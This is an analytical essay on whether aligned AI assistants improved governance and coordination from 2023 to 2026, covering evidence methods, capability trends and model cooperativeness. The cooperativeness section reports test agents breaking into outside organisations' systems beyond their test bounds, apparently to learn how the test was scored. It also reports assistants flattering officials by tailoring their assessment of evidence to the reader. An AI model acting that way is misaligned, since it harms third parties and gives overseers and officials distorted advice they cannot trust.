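# Whether capable AI assistants improved governance and coordination, 2023–2026

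## The claim that aligned AI would help solve other risks

An assistant model is a general-purpose language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Copilot, trained to follow its user's instructions. Developers first train the model to predict text, which gives it broad knowledge, and then train it further on examples and ratings from people who judge how well it did what they asked. It can draft a letter, summarise a report or write a computer program. Capable assistants have been widely available since 2023.

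Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend it to pursue. Writers often confuse two senses of the word. Intent-aligned AI tries to do what its user or operator wants, even if that harms others, so it would help a swindler commit fraud. Value-aligned AI would do what is good, or what people would collectively want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Assistant models are close to intent-aligned AI, except that their developers also train them to refuse some harmful requests. The best-known worry about misalignment is that if a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, pursued goals of its own, people might be unable to stop it from taking control.

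Other dangers would remain even if every AI system faithfully served its owner. Criminals or terrorists could use AI to carry out cyberattacks or help make biological weapons, including engineered pathogens that could start a pandemic. Drone swarms and other new weapons could make war more destructive. A small group could use AI to seize or keep control of a state, because an automated army would obey orders that the soldiers and officials a dictator normally depends on might refuse. Developers, or the countries behind them, could race one another and skimp on safety for fear of falling behind. Most of these are problems of governance, which covers how governments, companies and international bodies make, carry out and enforce collective decisions. Many are also problems of coordination, in which parties with partly opposed interests try to reach and keep an arrangement that each prefers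 to acting alone.

### The bottleneck claim

Many people who expect superintelligent AI think that all of this depends on alignment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on how society should prepare for AI compressing decades of research into years, describes their view as "all or nothing". Either developers fail to align AI and humanity permanently loses control, or they succeed and people then use AI to solve every other problem. The bottleneck claim is the view that progress against every other AI risk depends on aligning AI models. The argument for it has four premises.

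1. AI systems far more capable than humans will probably arrive within a few decades.
2. If those systems are misaligned they will take control, and earlier progress against other risks will count for nothing.
3. If AI systems are aligned, they will help humanity to solve its other risks.
4. Their help will be large enough, and will come early enough, that separate work on those risks today adds little.

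The conclusion is that alignment should come first and the other risks can wait. The record of assistant models since 2023 bears on premise 3, called "the premise" below.

If premise 2 is right, alignment is necessary even if premise 3 is false, because people who have lost control of their future cannot fix anything else in it. A poor record for assistants would therefore weaken the claim that alignment brings the other solutions with it, but would not show that alignment is unimportant. Premise 4 is stronger than premise 3, and a person can accept the first three premises but reject it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* comes close to that position, since it says aligned superintelligence could solve some of the other challenges but not all of them.

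Drug research shows most clearly why premise 4 is appealing. If AI is about to speed up drug discovery, a chemist who searches for candidate molecules by hand this year will find them only slightly sooner than AI would have. The same paper accepts this reasoning for drugs but objects to extending it to treaties, institutions and the distribution of power.

### Three versions of the premise

Supporters of the premise do not all have the same AI systems in mind. The boldest version is that today's assistants already help, but few writers fully defend it. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), an essay by Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, says only that people who work on large risks might already get some benefit from AI. The boldest version is also the easiest to check, because if it is true, there should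 be signs of it from 2023 to 2026.

A more cautious version holds that somewhat stronger assistants will help. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) relies on this version in a series of proposals for how "near-term AI systems" could improve reasoning and coordination. In Forethought's *ai for civilizational sanity*, Cotton-Barratt and his colleague Rose Hadshar discuss, among other topics, whether language models are now good enough to start building tools that meaningfully improve public discourse. They treat this as an open question, so they are not claiming that such tools have already improved it.

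The cautious version of this claim depends on a period when AI is capable enough to help but not to decide the outcome by itself. In *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, Michael Dickens examines a plan in which developers would build human-level assistants, stop short of superintelligence, and have the assistants work on the problems that alignment leaves unsolved. Somebody would have to enforce that limit. Otherwise, all the work must be done after AI greatly raises productivity and before it controls the future, and Dickens thinks that would be enough time only if the problems turned out to be much easier than they look. He also expects AI to become good at AI research before it becomes good at philosophy, in which case it would start speeding up its own development while the philosophical questions were still open.

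The last version of the claim is that only superintelligent AI will help enough. Weak results from today's assistants don't count against this version, because it does not imply that they would be strong, and strong results would support it only a little. Nobody can test it directly until superintelligence exists. Evidence about assistants is therefore much more relevant to some of the three versions than to others, and the rules for interpreting it need a separate discussion.

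### The constructive case

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt believe that rapid AI progress is the greatest driver of existential risk today (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential). They also think that some applications of AI would lower that risk. They sort the promising ones into epistemic applications, which help people see what the problem is; coordination-enabling applications, which help them agree on a response; and risk-targeted applications, which help them carry it out.

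Forecasting is the most straightforward epistemic application. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026), a companion piece on strategic awareness, describes a hypothetical service that people would query like a search engine. They would ask about a future event and get a probability as accurate as one from a superforecaster, a person with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. The service could help governments see dangers sooner, which would give them longer to prepare. If it had a strong public record, it could also give rival parties a common estimate of what is coming, so that they stop bargaining from incompatible expectations. This second use would require much more than accuracy, because both rivals would have to trust the same system.

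Automated negotiation is one way AI could help parties coordinate. Suppose two developers would each delay a dangerous model if the other did the same, but neither will reveal how long a delay it could bear, because that would weaken its bargaining position. Each could brief an AI delegate in confidence. The delegates would consider many possible bargains, report only terms that both sides can accept, and erase everything else. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes the two features this idea depends on. AI can process huge amounts of data quickly, which makes talks among many parties more tractable, and a sufficiently secure system can handle information that the parties would never show one another. A similar system could inspect a sensitive site under an arms treaty and reveal only whether the site's owner is complying.

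The mechanism has limits that greater intelligence would not remove. Secrecy protects a party that tells the delegates the truth but gives it no reason to do so, and exaggerating its minimum may still win it better terms. If no bargain exists that both sides prefer to no deal, no negotiator can find one. The tools work best where parties already want an agreement but lack the time, information or trust to reach one.

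Risk-targeted applications include defences against engineered pandemics. Better DNA synthesis screening, the checks that makers of synthetic DNA run on orders and customers, would recognise an order for parts of a dangerous virus and block it before it shipped. If screening failed, AI-assisted surveillance of infections could detect the outbreak while there was still time to contain it. Information security is another risk-targeted application, and it shows how the classes overlap, because an agreement not to race is easier to keep when a developer can protect its models from theft. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also list automated research into AI safety, but this would help with alignment itself, so it does not bear on whether aligned AI would help solve other risks.

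Much of the case then depends on the order in which capabilities arrive. A screening system that arrives a few months before models can help design a pathogen is far more useful than one that arrives a few months after. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect markets to supply most valuable tools soon after they become feasible, but the delay may be weeks for obviously profitable products and many months or even years for products that few customers will pay for. They propose to close these gaps by collecting specialised training data, building software around existing models, directing computing power to the chosen uses and removing obstacles to adoption. They note that for some applications the main obstacle will lie outside the AI technology.

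Their essay therefore only partly supports the bottleneck claim. It supports the premise by describing in some detail how AI could reduce other risks, but it undercuts premise 4. The essay proposes that perhaps 30% of people in the existential-risk field should focus on helpful applications now, which would be pointless if those applications followed from alignment without further effort. For a capable model to improve an outcome, people must have access to it, use it and change a decision as a result, and alignment guarantees none of these steps.

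Forethought also acknowledges that the tools could do damage. A small clique could use better coordination to take power and keep it. Governments could use technology that makes their promises binding to make binding threats as well. A society might lock in choices before it is wise enough to make them well. Forethought's 2026 series adds that even with all the proposed tools in use, deep disagreements about values could persist and progress could still be very fast, so the challenges might prove insurmountable. Forethought promises fewer avoidable mistakes, which is much less than the all-or-nothing view expects.

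### Why alignment might not be enough

The first difficulty is other developers. *Is AI Alignment Enough?* argues that if somebody solved alignment today, laboratories that do not care about alignment would carry on as before, and one of them would eventually build the dangerous system anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, proposed that the aligned AI perform a "pivotal act", a drastic step to stop everyone else. His stock example is burning all GPUs, the chips on which AI runs. *Is AI Alignment Enough?* treats such an act as control over human beings by force, and concludes that an arrangement to keep people from building unsafe AI was needed all along.

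A reader commented under the essay that the aligned AI might instead design a better system of government. The answer was that a rival would build an unaligned superintelligence within about six months, too soon for the world to adopt a new system willingly. The six months are a guess, but the reply is right that the problem is how long people take to accept a good plan. The essay's larger conclusion, that restraint among humans is both necessary and sufficient, is less well supported. Restraint is sufficient only because the essay defines the goal as avoiding mass death from AI, which excludes the risks of natural pandemics and ordinary wars.

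A milder form of the difficulty arises even if the successful laboratory publishes its method. If the method works only for models below a certain level of capability, a competitor can gain customers by exceeding that level, but its models are no longer guaranteed to be aligned. Unaligned AI would then still exist despite the published solution.

Intent-aligned AI does what its controller wants, so its effect on the concentration of power depends on who controls it. Alignment would make it a more dependable tool for a company or a general with bad plans. A company that owned the first such system would answer to shareholders, whom nobody elected to decide for humanity, and governments would have strong reasons to seize it. The owner could ask the AI to design a fair way of handing over control, but outsiders would have good reason to distrust even a sound plan. If the owner had to hold off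 a government while the plan took effect, it might need to use or threaten force. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accordingly lists takeover by the humans who control superintelligence alongside takeover by the AI.

The same paper's main argument is that some challenges will arrive before aligned superintelligence does. For example, a group seeking power could use moderately capable AI to entrench itself, and then control the stronger AI that came later. Some remedies are also available only in advance. The United States and China could agree now that whichever wins the race will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A guaranteed fifth of the world's future resources has the same average value as a one-in-five chance of all of them, so a party that values each additional share less than the one before will prefer the guarantee. Both sides can therefore gain from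 such a deal while neither knows who will win. Once one side has won, it no longer has this reason to share, and even excellent advice from an AI would not change that.

Timing is a particular problem for the cautious version of the premise. Before AI is highly capable, it may be too weak to solve these problems, and by the time it is highly capable, the problems are already here. This matters more for treaties, which are useless unless they are in place when a crisis comes, than for screening or forecasting, where work can begin with moderately capable AI and improve in steps.

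The last objection is that obedient AI would not solve problems that few people care to fix. Besides misuse and malevolent rulers, Dickens lists several problems of this kind, including the welfare of animals and of AI systems. His example is factory farming, which continues even though, he writes, nearly all moral philosophers agree that it is wrong. An AI that serves people's wishes would help to run the farms. This argument needs some adjustment for the risks that most policy addresses, because hardly anybody wants a pandemic or a nuclear war. A race between developers speeds up because each AI obediently helps its own laboratory to go faster. Better negotiation could help there, provided that the laboratories ask for it.

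### The reply, and the sense of alignment it needs

An obvious reply to all these objections is that they underestimate superintelligence. A commenter on *We won’t solve post-alignment problems by doing research* argued that once developers have solved "adequate values for an autonomous superintelligence", the superintelligence will probably solve the other problems. On this view, it would not wait for a government to ask about pandemics, assist a coup because its owner ordered it to, or keep factory farms open because customers like cheap meat.

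The reply's reasoning is sound or nearly sound, but it works because it changes the meaning of "aligned". The AI it describes must be value-aligned, since an AI that only carried out people's wishes would inherit their conflicts and indifference. It must be autonomous, so that it can act even when nobody consults it. It must also be powerful enough to overcome people who prefer the status quo, which means that people have handed over much of their control. Some people want alignment precisely to avoid handing over that control.

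Comments below the essay draw the same distinction between an AI that works out ethics and then behaves ethically and one that does what people want. They add that almost nobody is working on the first kind. Another reader cited Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, as an exception, because he had spoken in an interview about AI that cares about sentient life. The response was that he seemed to expect this result but had published nothing to show that he was working towards it. The technical obstacle is that developers train AI by judging its output, and nobody knows how to judge philosophy at the level required. Dickens observes that experts can tell that Kant is better than an undergraduate, but it is doubtful that they can rank Kant against Hume. A system that found the right answers would also have to act on them when its users wanted something else.

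Much of the bottleneck claim's force comes from switching between two senses of "alignment". Premise 2 seems urgent because of the problem laboratories are working on, which is mostly how to make AI do what its developers and users intend. Premise 3 sounds almost self-evident because the reader pictures an AI that is good. If both premises refer to intent alignment, premise 3 becomes an empirical claim about what people will ask for and what they will do with the answers. Assistant models are evidence about this claim, since they mostly do what their users ask. Premise 3 is close to true by definition if both premises refer to value alignment, but current alignment work may not achieve that.

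## What would count as evidence for or against the claim

An assistant cannot prevent a flood or a pandemic just by answering a question well. Somebody has to receive the answer and act on it, and the action has to work. Help from a model therefore passes through five links before it reduces any risk:

1. Capability: the model can do the task to a useful standard.
2. Access: the people responsible for the task have the model, and the model has the data it needs.
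3. Use: those people apply it to that task.
4. Changed decision: they decide something that they would not have decided without it.
5. Better outcome: the new decision turns out better than the old one would have.

### A flood-defence decision

A hypothetical ministry has money for one large flood scheme. It can raise the river wall around the capital, or build pumps and restore wetlands near three smaller towns. The towns are in more danger than the capital, because rainfall upstream has changed since engineers last mapped the risk. An official wants an AI assistant to go through forty years of river records and recommend a scheme.

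The model may not be good enough. It could misread the older records or rely on the outdated map, and recommend the wall. Even if it is good enough, the ministry's hydrologists may have no licence for it, or security rules may stop them from uploading the unpublished survey that shows the change in rainfall. Even with a licence and permission, they may use the assistant only to shorten a briefing note they have already written, and never ask it about the map.

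Suppose they do ask, and the minister receives an accurate case for protecting the towns. She may still choose the wall because she promised it before the election. The fourth link also fails if the ministry's own engineers had already persuaded her to protect the towns, because the assistant's advice, though right, then changed nothing. Even if the advice does change her mind, the towns may gain little. A contractor could finish the pumps a year too late, or the new defences could encourage developers to build on land that a bigger storm will flood.

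If each of the five links held with a probability of 0.7, given that the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would hold about 17% of the time. If the model were perfect, so that the capability link always held, this would rise only to 24%.

Evaluators of aid programmes often see the same pattern. *Using the causal chain to make sense of the numbers*, from the development evaluation organisation 3ie, describes it as a "funnel of attrition". Some of the people a project is meant to help never hear of it, some who hear of it never turn up, and some who turn up do nothing differently afterwards. For example, a social fund was much better known in Malawi than in Zambia, but the same low share of people in both countries took an active part in the meeting where the community chose its project. The study found no effect on social capital, which the fund was supposed to build. White (2018), in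 *Theory-based systematic reviews*, uses the funnel to explain why effects shrink further along the causal chain. When the number of people drops sharply at one step, evaluators can look there for the problem.

### Why minutes saved are not better decisions

High test scores are evidence about an assistant's capability and time savings are evidence about its use, but neither is evidence that anyone made better decisions. Research in other fields shows that much of the potential benefit can be lost before decisions improve.

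Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what the patient should do. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or to a control group that could use any source. When the models received the full scenario, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. When people consulted the same models, a relevant condition came up in about 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. The users then named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers, which was worse than the control group. Scores on medical exam questions did not predict these failures. The trial shows that a model can do a task well by itself and still give its users no advantage. The gap may be smaller for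 a ministry with a current assistant, because the models tested, which included GPT-4o, are now old and the participants were members of the public rather than officials.

Some of the gains from AI are lost even when people use the tools skilfully. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 software developers, matching those who adopted AI tools with similar developers. The most autonomous tools brought the total increase in coding activity to 180%. According to MIT Sloan, however, this produced only 50% more projects and 30% more releases, with no matching rise in downloads or user reviews. Demirer and colleagues attribute the loss to human bottlenecks later in production. They estimate that AI and human effort are strong complements, so more AI is a poor replacement for scarce human work. In government, that might be a minister's attention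 or a parliament's consent.

The British government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, contains a hypothetical trial much like the flood example. Civil servants use a language model to write briefing notes for ministers, and the evaluators list a change in the "quality of decision making" among the expected impacts. But they measure only the time per note and the quality of the notes. In the invented results, a note takes 3 hours 15 minutes with the model and 4 hours 55 minutes without it, and experts rate the notes about equally. Each person in both groups writes around five notes, so those with the model save more than eight hours each. The trial doesn't measure what they did with those hours or whether any minister decided anything differently. That is a reasonable limit for a quick pilot, but even a perfectly run trial of this kind would leave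 the last two links untested.

Time can also be a poor measure of the work's value. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed 349 technical workers about their use of AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median estimates of the gain in value were only 1.4 to 2 times. One reason is that people take on tasks that AI has made quick. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken too long, even though the project hardly needs it.

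Medicine has long relied on early measures, sometimes with harmful results. *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* describes the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, in which drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats but increased deaths from them. Doctors have good reason to trust blood pressure as a measure. Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, points out that separate trials had shown that lowering it reduces strokes and heart attacks, so a new drug for high blood pressure needs only to lower it. Minutes saved could become a similarly trusted measure if somebody showed that ministries that save time on paperwork go on to make better decisions.

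Evidence about the early links in the causal chain is more useful for ruling out an effect than for showing one. If a ministry's hydrologists never open the assistant, it cannot have improved their advice, and researchers can establish this without studying the floods.

### The counterfactual problem

To credit an AI system with an effect in either of the last two links, an evaluator has to estimate the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the system.

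Suppose floods cost a country £400 million in 2022 and £500 million in 2026. If they would have cost £550 million in 2026 without AI assistants, the assistants saved £50 million even though costs rose. If instead a dry winter cut the 2026 cost to £300 million, and it would have been the same without assistants, they contributed nothing. A trend alone therefore doesn't show whether assistants helped. An optimist can claim that any bad year would have been worse without AI, and a sceptic can attribute any good year to luck, but both need an estimate of what would have happened without AI to support their claims.

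The premise is about whether aligned AI helps with the risks people face, including those that AI creates. The right comparison is therefore with a world that has the same dangers but lacks that help, rather than a world without any AI, which would also lack the cyberattacks and forgeries that AI has made easier. By this standard, assistants could be helping regulators a great deal even while regulators fall further behind.

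Another difficulty is that assistants are available to everybody. If the ministry uses one to plan the pumps, landowners can use another to write their legal objections. Each side may be better off than if it alone had no AI, so a trial that compares individuals with and without the tool would record two successes, even though the scheme may be no further along. This problem matters most for coordination, since a negotiator who gets better terms with AI may have got them at the other party's expense.

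### What each kind of study can show

| Design | Comparison | Links it can best test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | People with and without the assistant, chosen by lot | Access, use and small decisions | Rarely reaches large decisions or distant outcomes |
| Before-and-after survey | The same people at two dates | Use, as users perceive it | Other changes and mistaken self-reports |
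| Process tracing | Rival explanations of one decision | Changed decision | Cannot estimate an average or net effect |
| Trend in an index | A country or the world over time | Outcome, without its cause | Cannot separate AI from everything else |

Randomised trials give the best evidence of what would have happened without the assistant. Because chance decides who gets it, the groups with and without it should on average differ in no other way. Trials suit tasks that many people do often, such as writing briefing notes, but are of little use for a treaty that a government negotiates once.

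Trials also become harder to run as a tool spreads. METR (2026) ran into this problem when it tried to repeat a trial from early 2025, in which AI had made experienced software developers take 19% longer on tasks. In the new trial, some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore missed people and tasks that AI probably helped most. Developers from the original trial now appeared to be 18% faster, but the confidence interval ran from 38% faster to 9% slower, and METR considers the result unreliable. Evaluators can partly avoid the problem by leaving the tool available to everybody and choosing at random who gets training or encouragement to use it. This measures the effect only on people whom the encouragement persuades, who may not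 be typical.

Surveys are cheaper, and they can cover a whole department. *Understanding the evaluations role in measuring the impact of AI interventions* (Chivite-Matthews, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) describes how the UK's Department for Business and Trade planned to survey staff before and after they received Redbox, an assistant built inside government, and to have them keep a diary for a week. This can show what people use the assistant for and what annoys them. But if a new minister or a reorganisation arrives in the same months, the survey cannot separate the effects of that change from the assistant's. People are also bad at judging their own time savings. In METR's trial from early 2025, developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points. The department planned to check the time savings reported for another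 assistant, Microsoft's Copilot, by watching staff do the same task with and without it.

If ministries adopt assistants at different dates, evaluators can compare the early adopters with the late ones over the same period. The comparison accounts for shocks that hit every ministry equally. It fails if the early adopters were already improving faster, which is likely if the best-run ministries are the first to buy new software.

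Process tracing comes closest to testing the fourth link. *Process Tracing for Program Evaluation* describes it as a method for inferring causes in a single case without an experiment. An investigator writes down the rival explanations for a decision, works out what traces each would have left, and looks for them. If the assistant changed the flood decision, there should be an early draft that favoured the wall, a record of the hydrologists' query, a later draft with the new risk figures, and some sign that the minister relied on them. Evidence that the finance ministry had vetoed the wall a week before anyone consulted the assistant would make the veto a much more likely explanation. Evaluators at the World Bank describe this as updating one's confidence in a theory as the evidence comes in. A trace is most useful when it would be common under one explanation and rare under the others. An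 official's statement that the assistant was helpful would therefore count for little, since officials might say so even if it hadn't changed the decision.

IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating* says the method can show how and why a cause produced an effect but cannot estimate an intervention's net effect. A few well-documented successes would prove that assistants can improve decisions, but would not show how often this happens or how many other decisions assistants made worse, particularly if the investigators chose cases because they had heard good things about them.

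Indexes of government effectiveness or armed conflict come closer to measuring what the premise is about. But they give one figure per country each year, and everything that happens in the country affects that figure. Many decisions also take years to show results. Flood defences, for example, might not face a serious storm until 2040.

Late effects are also hard to detect for a purely statistical reason. The economist David McKenzie illustrates this in the World Bank's *Statistical Power and the Funnel of Attribution*, with invented figures for a training programme that prepares firms to seek investment. Of 1,000 untrained firms, 250 are interested in outside investment and 10 eventually get it. Training doubles both numbers, to 500 and 20. With 1,000 firms in each group, a study would almost certainly detect the doubling of interest but would have only a 38% chance of detecting the doubling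 of investment. For a 90% chance, it would need 85 firms in each group to detect the effect on interest and 3,300 to detect the effect on investment. There are far fewer than 3,300 national governments, so studies could easily miss a large effect of assistants on rare outcomes such as wars or pandemics. McKenzie suggests measuring the early stages and multiplying by the known success rates of the later ones, but researchers would first have to measure those rates for ministers' decisions.

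### How much a poor record should count

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. It starts from a prior, the probability that a person gave the claim beforehand, and needs two likelihoods: the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The updated probability is

(prior × likelihood if true) ÷ [(prior × likelihood if true) + ((1 − prior) × likelihood if false)].

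Let the evidence be "no measurable improvement in outcomes by 2026". All the figures below are illustrative, and none is an estimate.

The first version of the premise is that today's assistants already help, and its prior probability is set at 0.6. If it is true, three years of wide use should probably have produced a measurable improvement, so the likelihood of seeing none is 0.3. If it is false, we would expect no improvement, but governance might have improved for other reasons, so the likelihood is 0.9. Seeing no improvement should therefore lower the probability from 0.6 to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.36), or about 0.33, which makes this version about twice as likely to be false as true.

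The version on which only superintelligent AI will help enough starts from the same prior. Even if it is true, there is little reason to expect a measurable improvement by 2026, so the likelihood is 0.85. If it is false, the likelihood is again 0.9. The posterior is 0.51 ÷ (0.51 + 0.36), or about 0.59, close to the prior of 0.6. The posterior for the version about somewhat stronger assistants should fall between those for the other two versions.

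| Version of the premise | Prior | Likelihood if true | Likelihood if false | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's assistants already help | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| Somewhat stronger assistants will help | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| Only superintelligent AI will help enough | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.59 |

The same record counts heavily against one version and hardly touches another, because what matters is the ratio of the two likelihoods.

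The likelihoods also depend on how well studies can detect a benefit. The figure of 0.3 assumes that a real benefit would usually show up in measurements. If studies were as weak as McKenzie's investment study, they would miss a real effect 62% of the time. Replacing 0.3 with 0.62 gives about 0.51 for the version of the claim about today's assistants, a much smaller drop.

Knowing why governance failed to improve is more informative than knowing only that it did. If assistants gave the ministry bad advice about floods, a far more intelligent system might well have given good advice, so the failure is only weak evidence about superintelligence. If the advice was excellent and the minister ignored it to keep an election promise, greater intelligence wouldn't obviously have helped. That kind of failure should also lower confidence in the superintelligence version of the claim, at least if the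 AI is intent-aligned and leaves the decision to the minister.

### Is a claim that survives any present evidence worth holding?

This calculation counts little against the superintelligence version of the claim, and a critic may well think it counts too little. If nothing that happens before superintelligence can count much against that version, its defenders are not testing it against evidence at all. They could also retreat to it whenever a bolder version fails. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who write for the AI company Mechanize, raise a similar complaint in a neighbouring debate. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they argue that a well-known book predicting that superintelligence will kill everyone contains far less evidence than such a claim requires. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay replied that it is a mistake to insist that only empirical evidence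 can support an argument.

The commenter is right that a claim about the future can rest on good reasoning before anyone can test it, and a claim that is hard to test may still be true. But that difficulty limits how confident both optimists and pessimists should be. Under the illustrative figures, a clear improvement by 2026 would have raised confidence in the version about today's assistants from 0.6 to about 0.91, but in the superintelligence version only to about 0.69.

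Defenders can reply better by naming later observations that would count as evidence. They might predict that as models improve, officials with access to them will change important decisions more often, and that independent reviewers will judge the changed decisions to be better. The prediction fails if much stronger models arrive and officials use them widely, but good advice still makes no difference to what governments do. Defenders have to specify in advance how capable the models must be and which decisions count, or they can always say that the models were not yet strong enough.

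This reply answers the objection that the premise is empty, but it does less to defend the bottleneck claim. Following that claim means neglecting some work before the decisive test can take place. Someone who put off work on pandemics or treaties could not get those years back if the prediction later failed.

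## How capable, cooperative and widely used the models were

Poor results since 2023 count against the premise that capable assistants improve governance and coordination only if the assistants were good enough to help, did what officials asked, and officials used them. All three conditions changed considerably between 2023 and 2026, and how far they were met depends on the task, such as drafting a letter or advising on a hard decision.

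### From GPT-4 to the models of late 2026

GPT-4 could already summarise a report or draft a speech when OpenAI released it in March 2023. Much of the progress since then has been on longer tasks. The best-known measure of this progress is the time horizon, which METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and times them. AI agents, which are models that use software tools to work step by step, then attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from how long a task takes people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works, and an agent that succeeds is usually several times faster than a person.

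| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

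The first four figures come from METR (2026), a January re-estimate that used a larger set of tasks. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled roughly every four and a half months.

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks, so the table leaves out the leading models of late 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In early December, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in the weekly newsletter *AI #197* that he found GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways, and that he still used Opus 5.5 for most things.

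The rate of growth is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error is possible because METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks. Multiplying the horizon by the same factor also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks that take people 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and the early gains after GPT-4 were less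 impressive than the table suggests.

METR's results are limited as evidence about governance mainly because its tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. A minister's adviser has to work out what the question is, remember what happened last time and guess what other people will accept. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

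OpenAI's *Research acceleration* measures agents on the work of the company's own researchers, which is closer to an ordinary job. In October 2026, agents working alone completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring the training of a model but only 35% of those that involved launching it. Agents therefore succeeded about half the time on real work of two to four hours, while Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours on METR's tasks eight months earlier. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that forecasts based on METR's chart badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He is right about the gap, but an assistant can help an official without finishing the job alone. A draft with mistakes can still save work if the official notices them.

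In November 2026, METR published newer tests of its own that included work that is harder to check, in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. The models were improving, however, and METR rated the newest ones "borderline above the bar" on test design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

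In the same month, Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reported that Claude and a human collaborator had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Software can check such a proof line by line, but not a plan for a pandemic treaty.

The period is therefore a fair test of whether assistants help with summaries, searches and first drafts, which they could do reasonably well throughout. It is a weaker test of whether AI can improve governments' judgement, because even the best models were only starting to reach a professional standard of judgement at the end of 2026.

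### Whether the models were cooperative

In ordinary use, assistants mostly did what people asked. The serious exceptions came in 2026, when agents that developers were testing broke into other organisations' systems without authorisation from the developers' staff. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their skill at cyberattacks. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during tests that had been set up wrongly.

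These agents were not intent-aligned in the relevant sense, because they left the test their developers wanted them to stay inside. METR thought the Hugging Face attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored, which suggests that the agents were pursuing their assigned task without respecting its limits. A study of what aligned AI does for the world should therefore leave out autonomous agents of this kind.

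Much of the evidence from this period is still usable despite the incidents. Most of the evidence from government concerns people who typed a request into an assistant, read the answer and decided what to do with it. Much of it also predates the incidents, which began in April 2026. If a department got little from its assistant in 2024, there is no reason to think the assistant was pursuing its own aims.

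Assistants are often sycophantic, meaning they shift their answers towards what the user seems to want. This failure is less dramatic but more relevant to government, because it happens in ordinary conversation. In *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (2026), Oliver Marsh of AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the social effects of automated systems, describes tests using prompts like those an official might write. He and his colleagues changed details such as which politician would read the answer. In some cases this reversed the model's assessment of the evidence, even though the prompt repeatedly asked for an evidence-based answer. The tests were small and do not show how often this happens.

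If an official asks for an honest assessment and the assistant tailors it to the minister, the official hasn't received the help she asked for. Imperfect alignment might therefore explain some of the disappointing results, and better-aligned models might do better. The assistants can fairly be described as "capable and mostly cooperative", but a defender of the premise can reasonably argue that they did not test fully aligned AI.

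### Adoption by governments

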